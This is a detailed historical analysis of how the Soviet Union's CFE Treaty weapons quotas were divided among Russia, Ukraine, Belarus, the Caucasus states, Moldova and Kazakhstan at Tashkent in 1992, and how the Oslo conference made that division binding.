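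Neither rule matches the final division. Of all the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the quota, Russia received 52.4 per cent, Ukraine 28.4 and Belarus 13.0. Russia and Ukraine each received close to what their own rule would have given them. Belarus received almost twice what Russia's rule offered it, and much of the difference came out of the small states' shares. The experts cannot have applied a single percentage per state to every type of weapon, because Ukraine received 31 per cent of the tanks but only about 25 per cent of the armoured combat vehicles. No written formula for the final figures has come to light. The experts may never have had one, and may have bargained over each type of weapon separately once the general shares were clear.

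### The Caucasus and Moldova

Grechaninov and Lartsev write that Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had basically agreed on their levels in the central region after four rounds of talks. Two further rounds in April and May failed to settle Russia's dispute with Moldova and the three Caucasus states.

These four states accounted for only about 6 per cent of the ground weapons in the final division, yet they held up the talks for a long time. The flank limits are a likely reason. All four states lay in the flank zone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* records that the Soviet Union could have no more than 1,850 tanks in active units there. Russia needed part of that allowance for its Leningrad and North Caucasus districts, and Ukraine needed some for the area around Odessa.

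Under Russia's own rule, the three Caucasus states and Moldova would have had 1,735 tanks between them. These would have come out of the same small allowance as the tanks for Russian troops just north of the Caucasus mountains. If the four states had kept all of their tanks in active units, only 115 would have remained for Russia and Ukraine on the flanks, which Russia could hardly have accepted.

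Armenia and Azerbaijan each demanded more tanks than the experts proposed. The war between them made these demands harder to meet, because a larger quota for one would have threatened the other. Russia's rule would have given Azerbaijan about 200 more tanks than Armenia, which Armenia had good reason to oppose. Both received the same quota as Georgia in every category, so the experts did not have to decide which side in the war deserved more weapons.

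### April in Moscow

In early April the Russian parliament voted not to ratify the treaty. The US history says the Soviet parliament had approved it in 1991, but the Los Angeles Times reported in December 1991 that the Soviet Union had not ratified it. Either way, the Soviet Union had never deposited its ratification, so Russia still had to act. Yeltsin intervened and declared that Russia would accept all the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. Russia ratified it on 8 July.

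Under Petrovskiy's January proposal, the Russian parliament would have been the only one in the former Soviet Union whose approval the treaty needed. With eight successor states, Russia could still have blocked the treaty by refusing to ratify it, but it could no longer act for the other seven.

Lynn Hansen, the US ambassador for the CFE Treaty, led a small delegation that month to Minsk, Kiev, Chisinau and Moscow to learn whether a deal was possible. In Moscow he also met representatives of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Kazakhstan. After ten days he concluded that all the new states wanted an agreement but that the smaller ones distrusted Russia's tactics and attitudes. He told Russia's first deputy foreign minister that an agreement was "there for the taking" if the Russians changed how they negotiated.

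The advice fits the Ukrainian account, in which Russia's first bid did more than anything else to unite the other delegations. But Hansen based his optimism on what governments told him as an American visitor, and they had little to gain by saying they did not want a deal. Armenia and Azerbaijan could sincerely want an agreement and still want more tanks than it offered.

Kazakhstan was less of an obstacle. According to a report in the 22 May issue of JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), President Nursultan Nazarbayev told the US ambassador to the CSCE on 6 May that his country was ready for "notable cuts" in conventional weapons, though he thought they would take time and the efforts of all CIS members. On 15 May Kazakhstan signed at Tashkent and accepted a quota of zero.

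### Western pressure and control of the weapons

These accounts support two explanations of the settlement. One is that Western governments forced it by setting a deadline. The other is that the quota had to be divided according to which states controlled the weapons, because those states could keep them whatever happened.

Grechaninov and Lartsev describe numerous letters and statements from leaders in the United States, Canada, Germany, France and elsewhere, warning the parliaments and governments of the new states not to draw out the talks. The leaders' main argument was that everything had to be ready for the treaty to enter into force by the Helsinki summit in early July. Foreign ministers were to meet in Oslo beforehand to confirm that it was ready. According to the US history, the monthly meetings at NATO headquarters also put pressure on the successor states. The two accounts largely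 agree, although Grechaninov and Lartsev, as Ukrainian officers, had less reason than an American agency to credit American diplomacy.

The pressure was partly financial, since compliance with the treaty had, according to the officers, become a condition for economic aid that the new states badly needed. In April President George Bush announced a Western package of 24 billion dollars for the CIS countries. It is unclear how much this influenced the division. *Beijing Review* does not connect the package to the quotas, and it reports Yeltsin's complaint that Western aid was just lip service. The Russian parliament voted against ratification that same month, despite the prospect of aid.

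A dispute over the Soviet forces in Germany shows more directly the influence a foreign payer could have. Germany had set aside 7.8 billion marks to house the officers who were going home. A Soviet-era plan put 17 of the new housing estates in Ukraine, seven in Russia and eight in Belarus. After Yeltsin took the forces under Russian jurisdiction by decree, Russia proposed two estates in Ukraine, 15 in Russia and seven in Belarus. Ukraine insisted on the old figures, and Kravchuk said in Bonn that he did not recognise the Russian commission in charge. Germany froze the money. Aleksandr Temerko, the Russian official who gave this account to a Moscow newspaper in May, blamed Ukraine, but the freeze hurt both countries and gave both a reason to settle.

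Even so, Western pressure explains the date of the agreement better than its terms. Neither account describes a Western government proposing a number of tanks for any state. The summit date had been under discussion since 10 January, and the three largest states had agreed on most of their shares before the last two rounds of talks. The deadline probably pushed the states to end the remaining dispute over the Caucasus and Moldova.

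Possession of the equipment better explains the shares of the three largest states. If the talks had failed, the treaty would not have entered into force and Ukraine would have kept every tank on its territory. Russia could not have removed them without Ukraine's consent, so it had little to offer in return for a smaller Ukrainian quota. The same reasoning would explain why Belarus's quota was so large for its size and population.

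But a republic gained little from having weapons on its soil unless it controlled the troops who held them. JPRS carried reports from around the end of May that the withdrawal of the former Soviet 7th Army from Armenia had been delayed and that the 14th Army was still in Moldova. The governments in Yerevan and Chisinau could not simply count these forces as their own, and they ended up with small quotas. The forces in Germany were on no republic's soil, and Russia claimed them by decree.

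The US history also gives much of the credit to the Russian military, and says there would have been no agreement without the military's detailed work. This is plausible, since someone had to divide the Soviet totals for five kinds of weapon among eight states while keeping within regional limits that cut across the new borders, and the general staff in Moscow knew where the equipment was.

The leaders signed the agreement in Tashkent on 15 May, three weeks before the Oslo conference and eight weeks before the Helsinki summit. Some of the new states had not ratified the treaty by July, so the West did not get quite what it had asked for in January. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces*, Fitzwater (1992) announced that the leaders in Helsinki had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally from 17 July and expected it to enter into force in the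 autumn.

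## The Tashkent figures of 15 May 1992

The eight leaders signed the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* in Tashkent. One of its several protocols sets each state's quota, and the figures below come from that protocol. For tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, the brackets show first the part of each quota that must stay in storage, then the part allowed in active units.

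| | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 (1,425 + 4,975) | 11,480 (955 + 10,525) | 6,415 (1,310 + 5,105) | 3,450 | 890 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 (950 + 3,130) | 5,050 (700 + 4,350) | 4,040 (800 + 3,240) | 1,090 | 330 |
| Belarus | 1,800 (275 + 1,525) | 2,600 (425 + 2,175) | 1,615 (240 + 1,375) | 260 | 80 |
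| Armenia | 220 (0 + 220) | 220 (0 + 220) | 285 (0 + 285) | 100 | 50 |
| Azerbaijan | 220 (0 + 220) | 220 (0 + 220) | 285 (0 + 285) | 100 | 50 |
| Georgia | 220 (0 + 220) | 220 (0 + 220) | 285 (0 + 285) | 100 | 50 |
| Moldova | 210 (0 + 210) | 210 (0 + 210) | 250 (0 + 250) | 50 | 50 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 13,150 (2,650 + 10,500) | 20,000 (2,080 + 17,920) | 13,175 (2,350 + 10,825) | 5,150 | 1,500 |
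| Soviet quota, 1990 | 13,150 (2,650 + 10,500) | 20,000 (2,080 + 17,920) | 13,175 (2,350 + 10,825) | 5,150 | 1,500 |

Every column adds up to the Soviet quota. For tanks, the sum is 6,400 + 4,080 + 1,800 + (3 × 220) + 210 = 13,150. The eight states' shares also add up to two smaller limits within the quota for armoured combat vehicles. The Budapest Agreement, in the copy on the Federation of American Scientists site, allowed the Soviet Union 12,250 of the better-armed types, which carry a cannon or a larger gun, of which no more than 1,000 could be the heaviest types.

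The agreement required only that the eight quotas together not exceed the Soviet one. The states claimed all of it, although they could have left part unclaimed, as NATO's members had done with their tank quota in 1990.

Only the entries for Russia and Kazakhstan include the words "in the area of application", because only these two states have land outside it. Ukraine's quota therefore limits its whole army, while Russia's limits only its forces west of the Urals. Lieutenant General Valeriy Mironov, Russia's deputy defence minister, used this point to reassure the Russian parliament on 8 July. According to a report that JPRS carried in August, he said Russia could still keep "powerful enough" reserves in the Urals and Siberia.

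Other parts of the agreement divide equipment that the five quotas do not cover. The Soviet Union could have 100 Mi-24 helicopters fitted for reconnaissance and similar work without counting them as attack helicopters. Russia received 50 of these, Ukraine 18, Belarus 16 and the four small states 4 each. A joint declaration, which binds the eight states politically but not legally, allows Russia 300 land-based naval combat aircraft and Ukraine 100. There are also caps on the equipment of naval infantry and coastal defence troops.

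The agreement also limited the armoured personnel carriers of the rocket forces that manned the nuclear missiles, to 700 for Russia, 585 for Belarus and 416 for Ukraine. As the missile sites in Belarus and Ukraine closed, their allowances were to pass to Russia. No other allowance in the agreement passes automatically from one state to another.

### What share each state received

Dividing each quota by the Soviet total gives these percentages:

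| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | All ground equipment | Aircraft | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 48.7 | 57.4 | 48.7 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 59.3 |
| Ukraine | 31.0 | 25.3 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
| Belarus | 13.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, each | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Moldova | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
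| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Russia received slightly less than half of the tanks and artillery. It received more than half of all ground equipment only because it got a larger share of the armoured combat vehicles, which made up 20,000 of the 46,325 ground weapons in the Soviet quota.

In January, Russia had asked for two-thirds of "the ground weapons of the former Soviet Union", according to the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history, in the chapter that appears online as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Second Crisis*. That could mean two-thirds of the quota, of the weapons in the treaty area, or of all Soviet weapons including those beyond the Urals, so the figure may not have the same base as the final 52 per cent.

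Russia's bid for tanks can safely be compared with what it received, because the two Ukrainian officers who described the talks give the bid as 8,800 tanks and express it as a percentage of the quota. Russia received 6,400, which was 2,400 (27 per cent) fewer than it had bid for. If its bid for other ground equipment was also for quota, Russia wanted about 30,900 weapons in all and received 24,295.

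Russia received two-thirds of the combat aircraft. Neither the officers nor the US history explains why its share of aircraft was so much larger than its share of ground weapons. The reason may be that aircraft are easier to move than tank divisions, so a republic had less control over the squadrons at its airfields.

Russia's quotas across all five categories total 28,635 weapons out of 52,975, or 54.1 per cent. Russia's "generalised indicator" of territory, population and borders would have given it exactly the same share. The match may be a coincidence, since the total counts a helicopter as equal to a personnel carrier, and the indicator's results for the other states are far from what they received. It would have given Ukraine 21.8 per cent and Belarus 6.6, but they received 27.5 and 12.0. Still, Russian negotiators may have defended an overall share and cared less about who received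 the rest.

Ukraine and Belarus together received 2,145 more tanks than Russia's rule would have given them. Of these, 714, or a third, came from Russia's share under the rule, and 865 came from the combined shares of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova. The remaining 566 would presumably have gone to Kazakhstan.

Belarus did especially well. Its quotas for tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery were all larger than Poland's, which the Budapest Agreement had set at 1,730, 2,150 and 1,610, although Poland had almost four times as many people. Belarus's quotas could reflect the equipment that the Soviet army had left there, but are very unlikely to reflect an assessment of what the country needed for its defence.

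A proper test of that explanation would compare each republic's quota with the weapons on its territory in 1990. But the tables that the Russian parliament's experts published in July 1992 give Soviet holdings only for the whole treaty area. A rough check is possible for Ukraine. According to a Moscow radio report translated by JPRS, Ukraine would have to eliminate 5,000 weapons under the treaty. Its five quotas add up to 14,590, so on that figure it had at most about 19,600 weapons, and fewer if it was below its quota in any category. It therefore had to give up at least a quarter of its weapons. The Soviet Union's excess, on the corrected figures of February 1991, was 27 per cent of its holdings.

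Ukraine seems to have made about the same proportional cut as the Soviet army as a whole, which is what the Ukrainian officers had argued for. But the 5,000 figure is a round number from a radio broadcast, and much equipment had moved since 1990.

Only Russia, Ukraine and Belarus received a storage allowance. The four small states can keep their entire quota in active units, which probably suited armies too small to justify fenced depots. If they had stored the same proportion of tanks as the Soviet Union, about one in five, each Caucasus state would have had 176 tanks in active units and 44 in a depot. Instead, the three larger states had to meet the entire Soviet storage requirement.

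### Dividing the flank limits

The treaty allows the eastern group 4,700 tanks in active units in the flank zone. Bulgaria and Romania lie entirely inside the zone, and their quotas of 1,475 and 1,375 tanks include none in storage. Subtracting these quotas leaves 1,850 tanks for the Soviet Union. The same subtraction gives 1,800 armoured combat vehicles and 2,775 artillery pieces.

The eight states divided these remainders as well. A later chapter of the agency's history, the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, sets out the result in a table by Dorn Crawford of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency:

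| Active units in the flank zone | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 700 | 580 | 1,280 |
| Ukraine | 280 | 350 | 390 |
| Moldova | 210 | 210 | 250 |
| Armenia | 220 | 220 | 285 |
| Azerbaijan | 220 | 220 | 285 |
| Georgia | 220 | 220 | 285 |
| Sum | 1,850 | 1,800 | 2,775 |

The Tashkent protocol gives the same figures once stored tanks are subtracted. It allows Russia 1,300 tanks on the flanks, of which 600 must be in storage, and Ukraine 680, of which 400 must be in storage, leaving 700 and 280. Moldova and the Caucasus states need no separate flank limit because their whole territory is in the zone, so their national quotas also serve as flank limits.

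These four states had a much larger share of the flank allowance than of the quota as a whole. Their 870 tanks were 6.6 per cent of the Soviet quota but 47 per cent of the tanks allowed in active units on the flanks. Russia had 49 per cent of all the tanks but only 38 per cent of the active ones on the flanks.

If Armenia had persuaded the others to let it have 50 more tanks, all in active units, the total would still have had to stay at 1,850. Russia's 700 would have fallen to 650, or Ukraine's 280 to 230, or Azerbaijan and Georgia would have had to give up tanks. Fifty tanks are less than 1 per cent of Russia's national quota, but 7 per cent of what Russia could keep active in its Leningrad and North Caucasus districts.

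The limits on Russia were even tighter for armoured combat vehicles. The four small states took 870 of the 1,800, or 48 per cent, and Russia could have only 580 of its 11,480 vehicles in active units on the flanks. Russia had more room in artillery, where the small states' share was 40 per cent and Russia's 1,280 pieces were a fifth of its national quota.

Storage could have eased this trade-off. Armenia or Azerbaijan could have had a larger quota without reducing Russia's active allowance if the additional tanks had stayed in storage. Another state would still have had to give up quota to keep the eastern group within its overall tank limit, and two countries at war had little use for tanks that could leave a depot only after 42 days' notice.

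The negotiators do not seem to have divided these limits by territory. Ukraine and Moldova, which shared the old Odessa district, were allowed a combined 490 active tanks on the flanks, and Moldova's share was 210, or 43 per cent. Stanislav Lunev, a former Soviet military intelligence officer writing for the Jamestown Foundation in 1995, estimated that Moldova occupied less than a third of the district.

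### The same quota for Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia

Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia received identical quotas in all five categories, although Azerbaijan has nearly three times as much land as Armenia and had about twice as many people in 1992. Georgia was between them on both counts. The agreement also gave the three identical limits for everything else it divided among them, including 11 heavy armament vehicles, 8 bridge-laying vehicles and 4 reconnaissance helicopters each.

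No account of the talks explains why the three Caucasus states' quotas match. They match in such small details that it is unlikely anyone calculated each state's needs separately. More probably, the experts settled on a total for the three states and divided it by three. Russia needed that total to be low because of the flank limits. The total of 660 tanks was less than half the 1,433 they would have had under Russia's own rule.

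The war over Nagorno-Karabakh was another reason to avoid finer distinctions. Russia's rule would have allowed Azerbaijan about three tanks for every two allowed to Armenia, and the other six states would have had to endorse that ratio while the two countries were fighting each other.

Equal quotas favoured Armenia, though. Compared with what Russia's rule would have allowed, Azerbaijan lost 345 tanks and Armenia 148, which eliminated Azerbaijan's advantage in permitted tanks. Armenia could now have about twice as many tanks per inhabitant as Azerbaijan. A small state arguably needs a certain minimum to defend itself whatever its population, but Azerbaijan could reasonably reply that it had more territory and longer borders to protect. A practical advantage of equal quotas was that neither government had to explain at home why its enemy had received more.

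### Moldova's 210 tanks and Kazakhstan's zero

Moldova received 10 fewer tanks, 10 fewer armoured combat vehicles and 35 fewer artillery pieces than each Caucasus state. It also received half as many combat aircraft and the same number of helicopters. Size does not explain the difference, since Moldova had more people than Armenia and slightly more land. Russia's rule had also placed Moldova below Armenia, at 2.3 per cent against 2.8, so the experts may have carried over its rough ranking. Moldova shared its part of the flank zone with Ukraine, which had only 280 active tanks there and so had reason to resist a larger Moldovan quota.

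The Moldovan government was more worried about the Russian troops still in the country than about ten tanks. One paragraph of the agreement makes Russia responsible for its forces awaiting withdrawal from the Baltic states, Poland and Germany, but does not mention Moldova. The official Romanian text, published by Moldova's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Convenție privind principiile şi modul de îndeplinire a Tratatului* (1992), records that Moldova signed on condition that this paragraph provide for the withdrawal of Russian units from its territory, but the wording did not change. Moldova had a right to 210 tanks, and the Russian army had its own tanks on Moldovan territory.

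Kazakhstan's quota of zero applied only to the strip of the country west of the Ural River, and it could station as many tanks as it liked in the rest of its territory. It therefore lost little by giving up weapons in the strip, provided that it did not expect to need heavy forces there. The other states gained more than Kazakhstan lost, because any tank it claimed would have come out of their quotas.

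Unlike the Baltic states, which had no quota and therefore no limit, Kazakhstan could not keep any tanks in its western strip without first obtaining a quota.

### Errors in the published figures

The Tashkent protocol on bridge-laying vehicles, armoured vehicles that carry a folding bridge for tanks, contains an error of its own. It gives the Soviet limit as 462 in active units but allocates 472: Russia 233, Ukraine 144, Belarus 64, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia 8 each, Moldova 7 and Kazakhstan none. On a literal reading, these allocations broke the agreement's own rule against exceeding the Soviet limit.

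The English text on the Federation of American Scientists site and the Romanian text from Moldova's Ministry of Foreign Affairs have the same eight numbers, so the mistake probably comes from the original or an early copy of it, rather than from a typing error in the English text.

The error is probably in Russia's figure. Dividing 462 bridge-layers in proportion to each state's tanks gives Ukraine 143, Belarus 63, each Caucasus state 8 and Moldova 7, all within one of the printed numbers. It gives Russia 225, but the printed number is 233. If Russia's entry were 223, the list would add up to exactly 462. Someone seems to have written one wrong digit, although only the original in the Belarusian archives could confirm it.

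The Romanian text also has errors. Article 2 is missing a "not", so as written the eight quotas exceed the Soviet total, the opposite of what the states agreed. The sentence is correct in the protocol on quotas in the same document. For the five main categories, the Romanian and English texts and the table in the US agency's history agree on every number. That table comes from the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies and dates from six days after the signing.

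Another chapter of that history, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting for TLE Among the Successor States*, contradicts this table. It says the Tashkent Agreement "authorized" Armenia to have 258 tanks, 641 armoured combat vehicles, 357 artillery pieces and 7 helicopters. The protocol gives it 220, 220, 285 and 50. The chapter's irregular numbers look more like a count of the equipment in Armenia, perhaps from a Russian list of what the departing army had handed over. Reading them as quotas would suggest that Armenia was entitled to almost three times as many armoured combat vehicles as Azerbaijan, when the two had the same limit.

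The chapter on the flanks correctly puts Russia's active ground equipment there at about 10 per cent of its national quota, but wrongly adds that more than 85 per cent "had to be placed in storage". Russia had to store 3,690 of its 24,295 ground weapons, or 15 per cent. Even in the flank zone, only 1,800 of the 4,360 weapons Russia was allowed had to be in storage. The writer may have confused the stored share with the active one, which is just under 85 per cent.

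Russian sources of the time need similar care. The parliamentary report translated by JPRS gives the Soviet quota as 13,300 tanks and 13,700 artillery pieces, but these were the treaty's limits for any single state, and the Soviet Union received less at Budapest. Its table also lists 995 stored armoured vehicles for Russia instead of 955. For the four small states, it lists as stored the 130 or 135 better-armed vehicles that each could keep in active units. In the flank columns, Russia's 1,300 tanks include those in storage while Ukraine's 280 do not, so comparing them directly makes Russia's advantage look almost twice as large as it was.

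The most obvious error is in the Interfax news agency's report of Mironov's speech on 8 July, which gives the number of weapons Russia could keep as 280,600. Russia's five quotas add up to 28,635, so Mironov almost certainly said 28,600.

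## How the division became binding: the Tashkent rules and the Oslo conference

The quotas that the eight states agreed on in Tashkent were not immediately binding. All eight still had to ratify the agreement, the CFE Treaty was not yet in force, and its text still named the Soviet Union as a party. The other 21 parties to the treaty also had to accept the eight new members and their quotas. They did so in Oslo three weeks later, without formally amending the treaty.

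### What the eight states promised one another

The *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* caps the sum of the eight quotas at the Soviet total. Most of its other articles cover duties that the Soviet Union had owed and that each of the eight successor states might otherwise have left to the others.

Former Soviet troops were still in several countries, including Germany, Poland and the three Baltic states. Article 1 makes Russia responsible for their weapons under the treaty until they withdraw. If a unit withdraws to another of the eight states, that state becomes responsible for the unit's weapons. For example, if a tank regiment moved from Germany to Belarus, Belarus would become responsible for its tanks, even if they put Belarus over its quota.

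The Romanian text published by Moldova's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits Poland from this list, probably because of a copying error. It also describes a single original in Russian, while the published English text describes originals in eight languages, all equally valid.

Article 4 lets the eight states transfer equipment due for destruction to one another if both sides agree. The duty to destroy the equipment then passes to the receiving state. Under Article VIII of the CFE Treaty, a state may lower its reduction liability only if another member of its group declares a matching increase, either in its own liability or in its holdings within its quota. If Moldova sent 20 surplus tanks to Ukraine for destruction, Moldova's liability would fall by 20 and Ukraine's would rise by 20.

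The eight states also agreed to share destruction sites to save money. The treaty already allowed this, but a small state with few tanks to destroy had good reason to want a firm promise that it could use a neighbour's plant.

Article 6 concerns inspections. Under the treaty, the number of inspections a state must accept is based on how many "objects of verification" it has, which are roughly the units and depots that hold equipment limited by the treaty. If the eight states had together declared fewer of these than the Soviet Union, foreign inspectors would have seen less. The eight therefore guaranteed that for the first 120 days after entry into force they would jointly accept at least as many inspections as the Soviet Union would have. The article does not divide this minimum among them.

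A state can leave the Tashkent Agreement on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, although Belarus, which keeps the original, must call consultations within 21 days of the notice. Leaving the CFE Treaty requires 150 days' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have endangered the state's supreme interests. These rules made it easier to leave the division than the treaty, but the Oslo conference made leaving the division much less useful.

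### How a quota can change

For changes to the quotas, the eight states adopted the Budapest procedure of 1990, under which all interested parties must consent to an increase. If Armenia wanted 250 tanks instead of 220, for example, another of the eight would have to give up 30, because their quotas already add up to the whole Soviet total. A state outside the eight, such as Poland, could not supply them, because the eight would then exceed that total.

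If Belarus is willing to give up the 30 tanks but Azerbaijan objects, Armenia must call consultations. Azerbaijan would surely count as an interested party, since it is a neighbour at war with Armenia. The agreement provides no vote, arbitrator or deadline after the consultations, so Azerbaijan can block the increase indefinitely.

As under the CFE Treaty, a state that reduces its army keeps its quota, and no other state may claim the unused part. This protects a state that disarms because it is short of money, as any of the eight might realistically have had to do in 1992. But the quotas can also end up far from what each state needs, and they can be corrected only by consent.

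The one exception is the allowance for the rocket forces' armoured personnel carriers, which passes from Belarus and Ukraine to Russia in proportion to the share of their missile sites that has closed. Once Belarus had removed half of its sites, for example, about 292 of its allowance of 585 carriers would pass to Russia. After all the sites in both countries had closed, Russia could have 1,701 carriers, the limit the Soviet Union had accepted for these forces in June 1991.

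All eight states consented to this transfer in advance, so none has to consent when it happens. It was probably easy to accept, because the carriers served troops who manned missile sites, and a country without such sites had no use for them. The carriers also did not count towards the quotas for armoured combat vehicles, so Belarus and Ukraine gave up nothing that their ordinary armies could have used. Nobody found a similar test for tanks, which do not stop being useful to a state on any particular date.

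### The Oslo conference of 5 June 1992

The parties needed to replace the Soviet Union in the treaty without reopening it. A formal amendment would have required every party's approval and then a new round of ratifications, including by the eighteen states that had already deposited theirs by early June.

All 29 states instead signed the *Final Document of the Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties* (1992), which left the wording of the treaty alone and declared how certain passages "shall be understood to read". The main changes were these:

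| Subject | Treaty text of 1990 | Reading agreed in Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| Parties named in the preamble | 22 states, including the Soviet Union | 29 states, with the eight successors in place of the Soviet Union |
| Eastern group | Six members of the Warsaw Pact | 13 named states |
| Eastern edge of the treaty area | Soviet land west of the Ural River and the Caspian Sea | Russian and Kazakh land west of the same line |
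| Odessa district in the flank zone | Part of the Soviet Union | Moldova and the Ukrainian part of the former district |
| Transcaucasus district in the flank zone | Part of the Soviet Union | Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia |
| Soviet share of the Joint Consultative Group's costs | Paid by the Soviet Union | Shared responsibility of the eight successors |

The change to the preamble had the largest legal effect, because the treaty could not enter into force until every state named there had ratified it. The parties agreed to read that list as naming eight successor states in place of the Soviet Union, which had not ratified the treaty, so it now needed ratification by those eight instead.

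The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition is the better source for the military zones, because the copy of the Final Document on the Federation of American Scientists site wrongly adds Canada, Poland and Portugal to the list of flank states.

In substance, the parties amended the treaty, though they called the change an understanding. A treaty that names the Soviet Union is not naturally read as naming Moldova. The Joint Consultative Group can settle ambiguities, but anything beyond minor technical improvements must go through the amendment procedure. The parties could bypass that procedure because every state with a right to object had signed. The Final Document also states that it "in no way alters" the parties' rights and obligations, which is accurate for the 21 older parties, since the group limits and their own quotas stayed the same.

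The document took effect on signature, so Overheid.nl's *Slotdocument van de Buitengewone Conferentie van Staten Partij* (1992) dates its validity from 5 June. At least one parliament, Greece's, nevertheless thought the document needed a law and ratified it in *Κύρωση του τελικού κειμένου της Έκτακτης Διάσκεψης των Χωρών*.

The Tashkent quotas themselves became binding through Article VII of the treaty. As the article requires, each state notified all the others of its quotas before the conference. A state may not exceed the levels it has notified, and a notification remains valid until the state replaces it with another. Ukraine notified a limit of 4,080 tanks, so when the treaty took effect, it would have to keep to that limit as an obligation to all 28 other parties, including the United States and Turkey, which had no part in the Tashkent Agreement. If Ukraine later left that agreement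 on 90 days' notice, the limit would still apply.

The Final Document also "notes" the Tashkent Agreement. It says that Articles 1 to 6 and 10 to 12, the four protocols and the joint declaration contain "necessary confirmations and information". It leaves out three articles:

- Article 7, on consultations among the eight.
- Article 8, on withdrawal.
- Article 9, which reserves each state's sovereign rights.

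The document gives no reason for the omission. Article 7 did not concern outsiders. The other two omitted articles could have caused trouble, because a successor might have cited its 90-day exit or its sovereign rights as a limit on what it owed the other 21 parties. Leaving them out avoided any suggestion that the 21 had accepted such limits. By noting the remaining articles, the conference recorded that the 21 had relied on what the eight successors confirmed in the Tashkent Agreement, but it did not make the 21 parties to that agreement.

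The eight also had to prepare for inspections. The Final Document gave every state until 1 July to supply any missing information, such as the units and depots it was responsible for as of 19 November 1990, the airports or crossings where inspectors could enter, and the names of its own inspectors.

One new commitment covered police and interior troops, whose armoured infantry fighting vehicles largely fall outside the treaty's limits. Without it, a state could have avoided its quota by moving vehicles from its army to its interior ministry. The parties promised not to increase these holdings above the level of November 1990, except that a state with few or none could increase them to 100 vehicles or 5 per cent of its quota for armoured combat vehicles, whichever was greater. Five per cent of Armenia's quota of 220 is only 11, so its limit would be 100. This exception was generous to the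 Caucasus states, since the extra vehicles could equal almost half the number their armies were allowed.

### Who must destroy how much

The treaty bases each state's reduction liability on its holdings at signature in November 1990, but the eight successor states had none then because they were not yet independent.

The Final Document answers this with two inequalities, which apply separately to each of the five kinds of weapon. Let H be a state's holdings at signature, Q its quota and R its reduction liability. For each state:

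R ≥ H − Q

For the eight successors together:

sum of R ≥ Soviet H − sum of Q

The second rule applies to states that have "jointly confirmed" the 1990 holdings as valid for them. This phrase very probably refers to Article 5 of the Tashkent Agreement, in which the eight states affirmed that the data the Soviet Union supplied when it signed the CFE Treaty "remains in force".

The corrected Soviet declaration lists 20,725 tanks, and the eight states' quotas add up to 13,150. Together, the states must therefore destroy or convert at least 7,575 tanks (20,725 − 13,150). The uncorrected figure of 20,694 would make this minimum 7,544.

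The first rule alone would not guarantee this. Suppose the eight states made the following claims about where the Soviet tanks were in 1990. The quotas are real, but the claims are invented.

| | Quota | Claimed holdings in 1990 | Minimum liability under the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 6,000 | 1,920 |
| Belarus | 1,800 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova, at their quotas | 870 | 870 | 0 |
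| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 13,150 | 19,870 | 6,720 |

Each state's liability matches its claim, so no state has broken the first rule. But the claims add up to 855 tanks fewer than the Soviet Union declared, and the liabilities are 855 short of 7,575. Under the second rule, the eight states must together take on liability for those 855 tanks.

Claims could easily fall short like this without anyone lying. If a tank was in Azerbaijan in November 1990 and the Soviet army moved it to Russia a year later, Azerbaijan could say that it never controlled the tank, and Russia could say that the tank was not on Russian territory when the treaty was signed. A tank that an armed group stole from a depot is harder still to assign, because neither the departing army nor the new government has it. Under the second rule, both tanks count toward the total regardless of these arguments, because the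 Soviet Union declared them.

The rule also gave the eight states a reason to claim the whole Soviet quota at Tashkent. For each tank in the quota that they left unclaimed, they would have had to destroy one more.

Its weakness is that it does not say which state must make up a shortfall. Russia and Azerbaijan could blame each other, and each could show that its own liability was correct. The Joint Consultative Group could discuss the matter, but it decides by consensus, so any of the eight states could block a decision that assigned the missing tanks to it. Such a shortfall did appear once the states had declared their real liabilities.

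The formula also leaves out the naval infantry and coastal defence troops. In June 1991 the Soviet Union had promised to cut another 933 tanks to offset those held by these troops. The Tashkent Agreement passes this duty to Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine must make all its cuts within the treaty area, while Russia may make some of its cuts beyond the Urals. The agreement does not specify how many of the 933 tanks each must destroy.

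### From provisional application to entry into force

The parties wanted the treaty in force by the Helsinki summit on 9 and 10 July. By mid-June, 11 of the 29 states had not deposited their ratifications. Lynn Hansen, the US ambassador for the treaty, concluded that the only way to meet the date was to apply the whole treaty provisionally. Lawyers in Washington rejected the idea at first, but Hansen won the argument. President Bush and leading senators agreed to the plan before Hansen proposed it to the other governments.

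Six more states deposited their ratifications between 6 and 9 July: Georgia, Moldova, Greece, Turkey, Azerbaijan and Ukraine. Of the remaining five, Portugal deposited its ratification in August and Russia on 3 September, although Russia's parliament had approved the treaty on 8 July. Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan deposited theirs later still.

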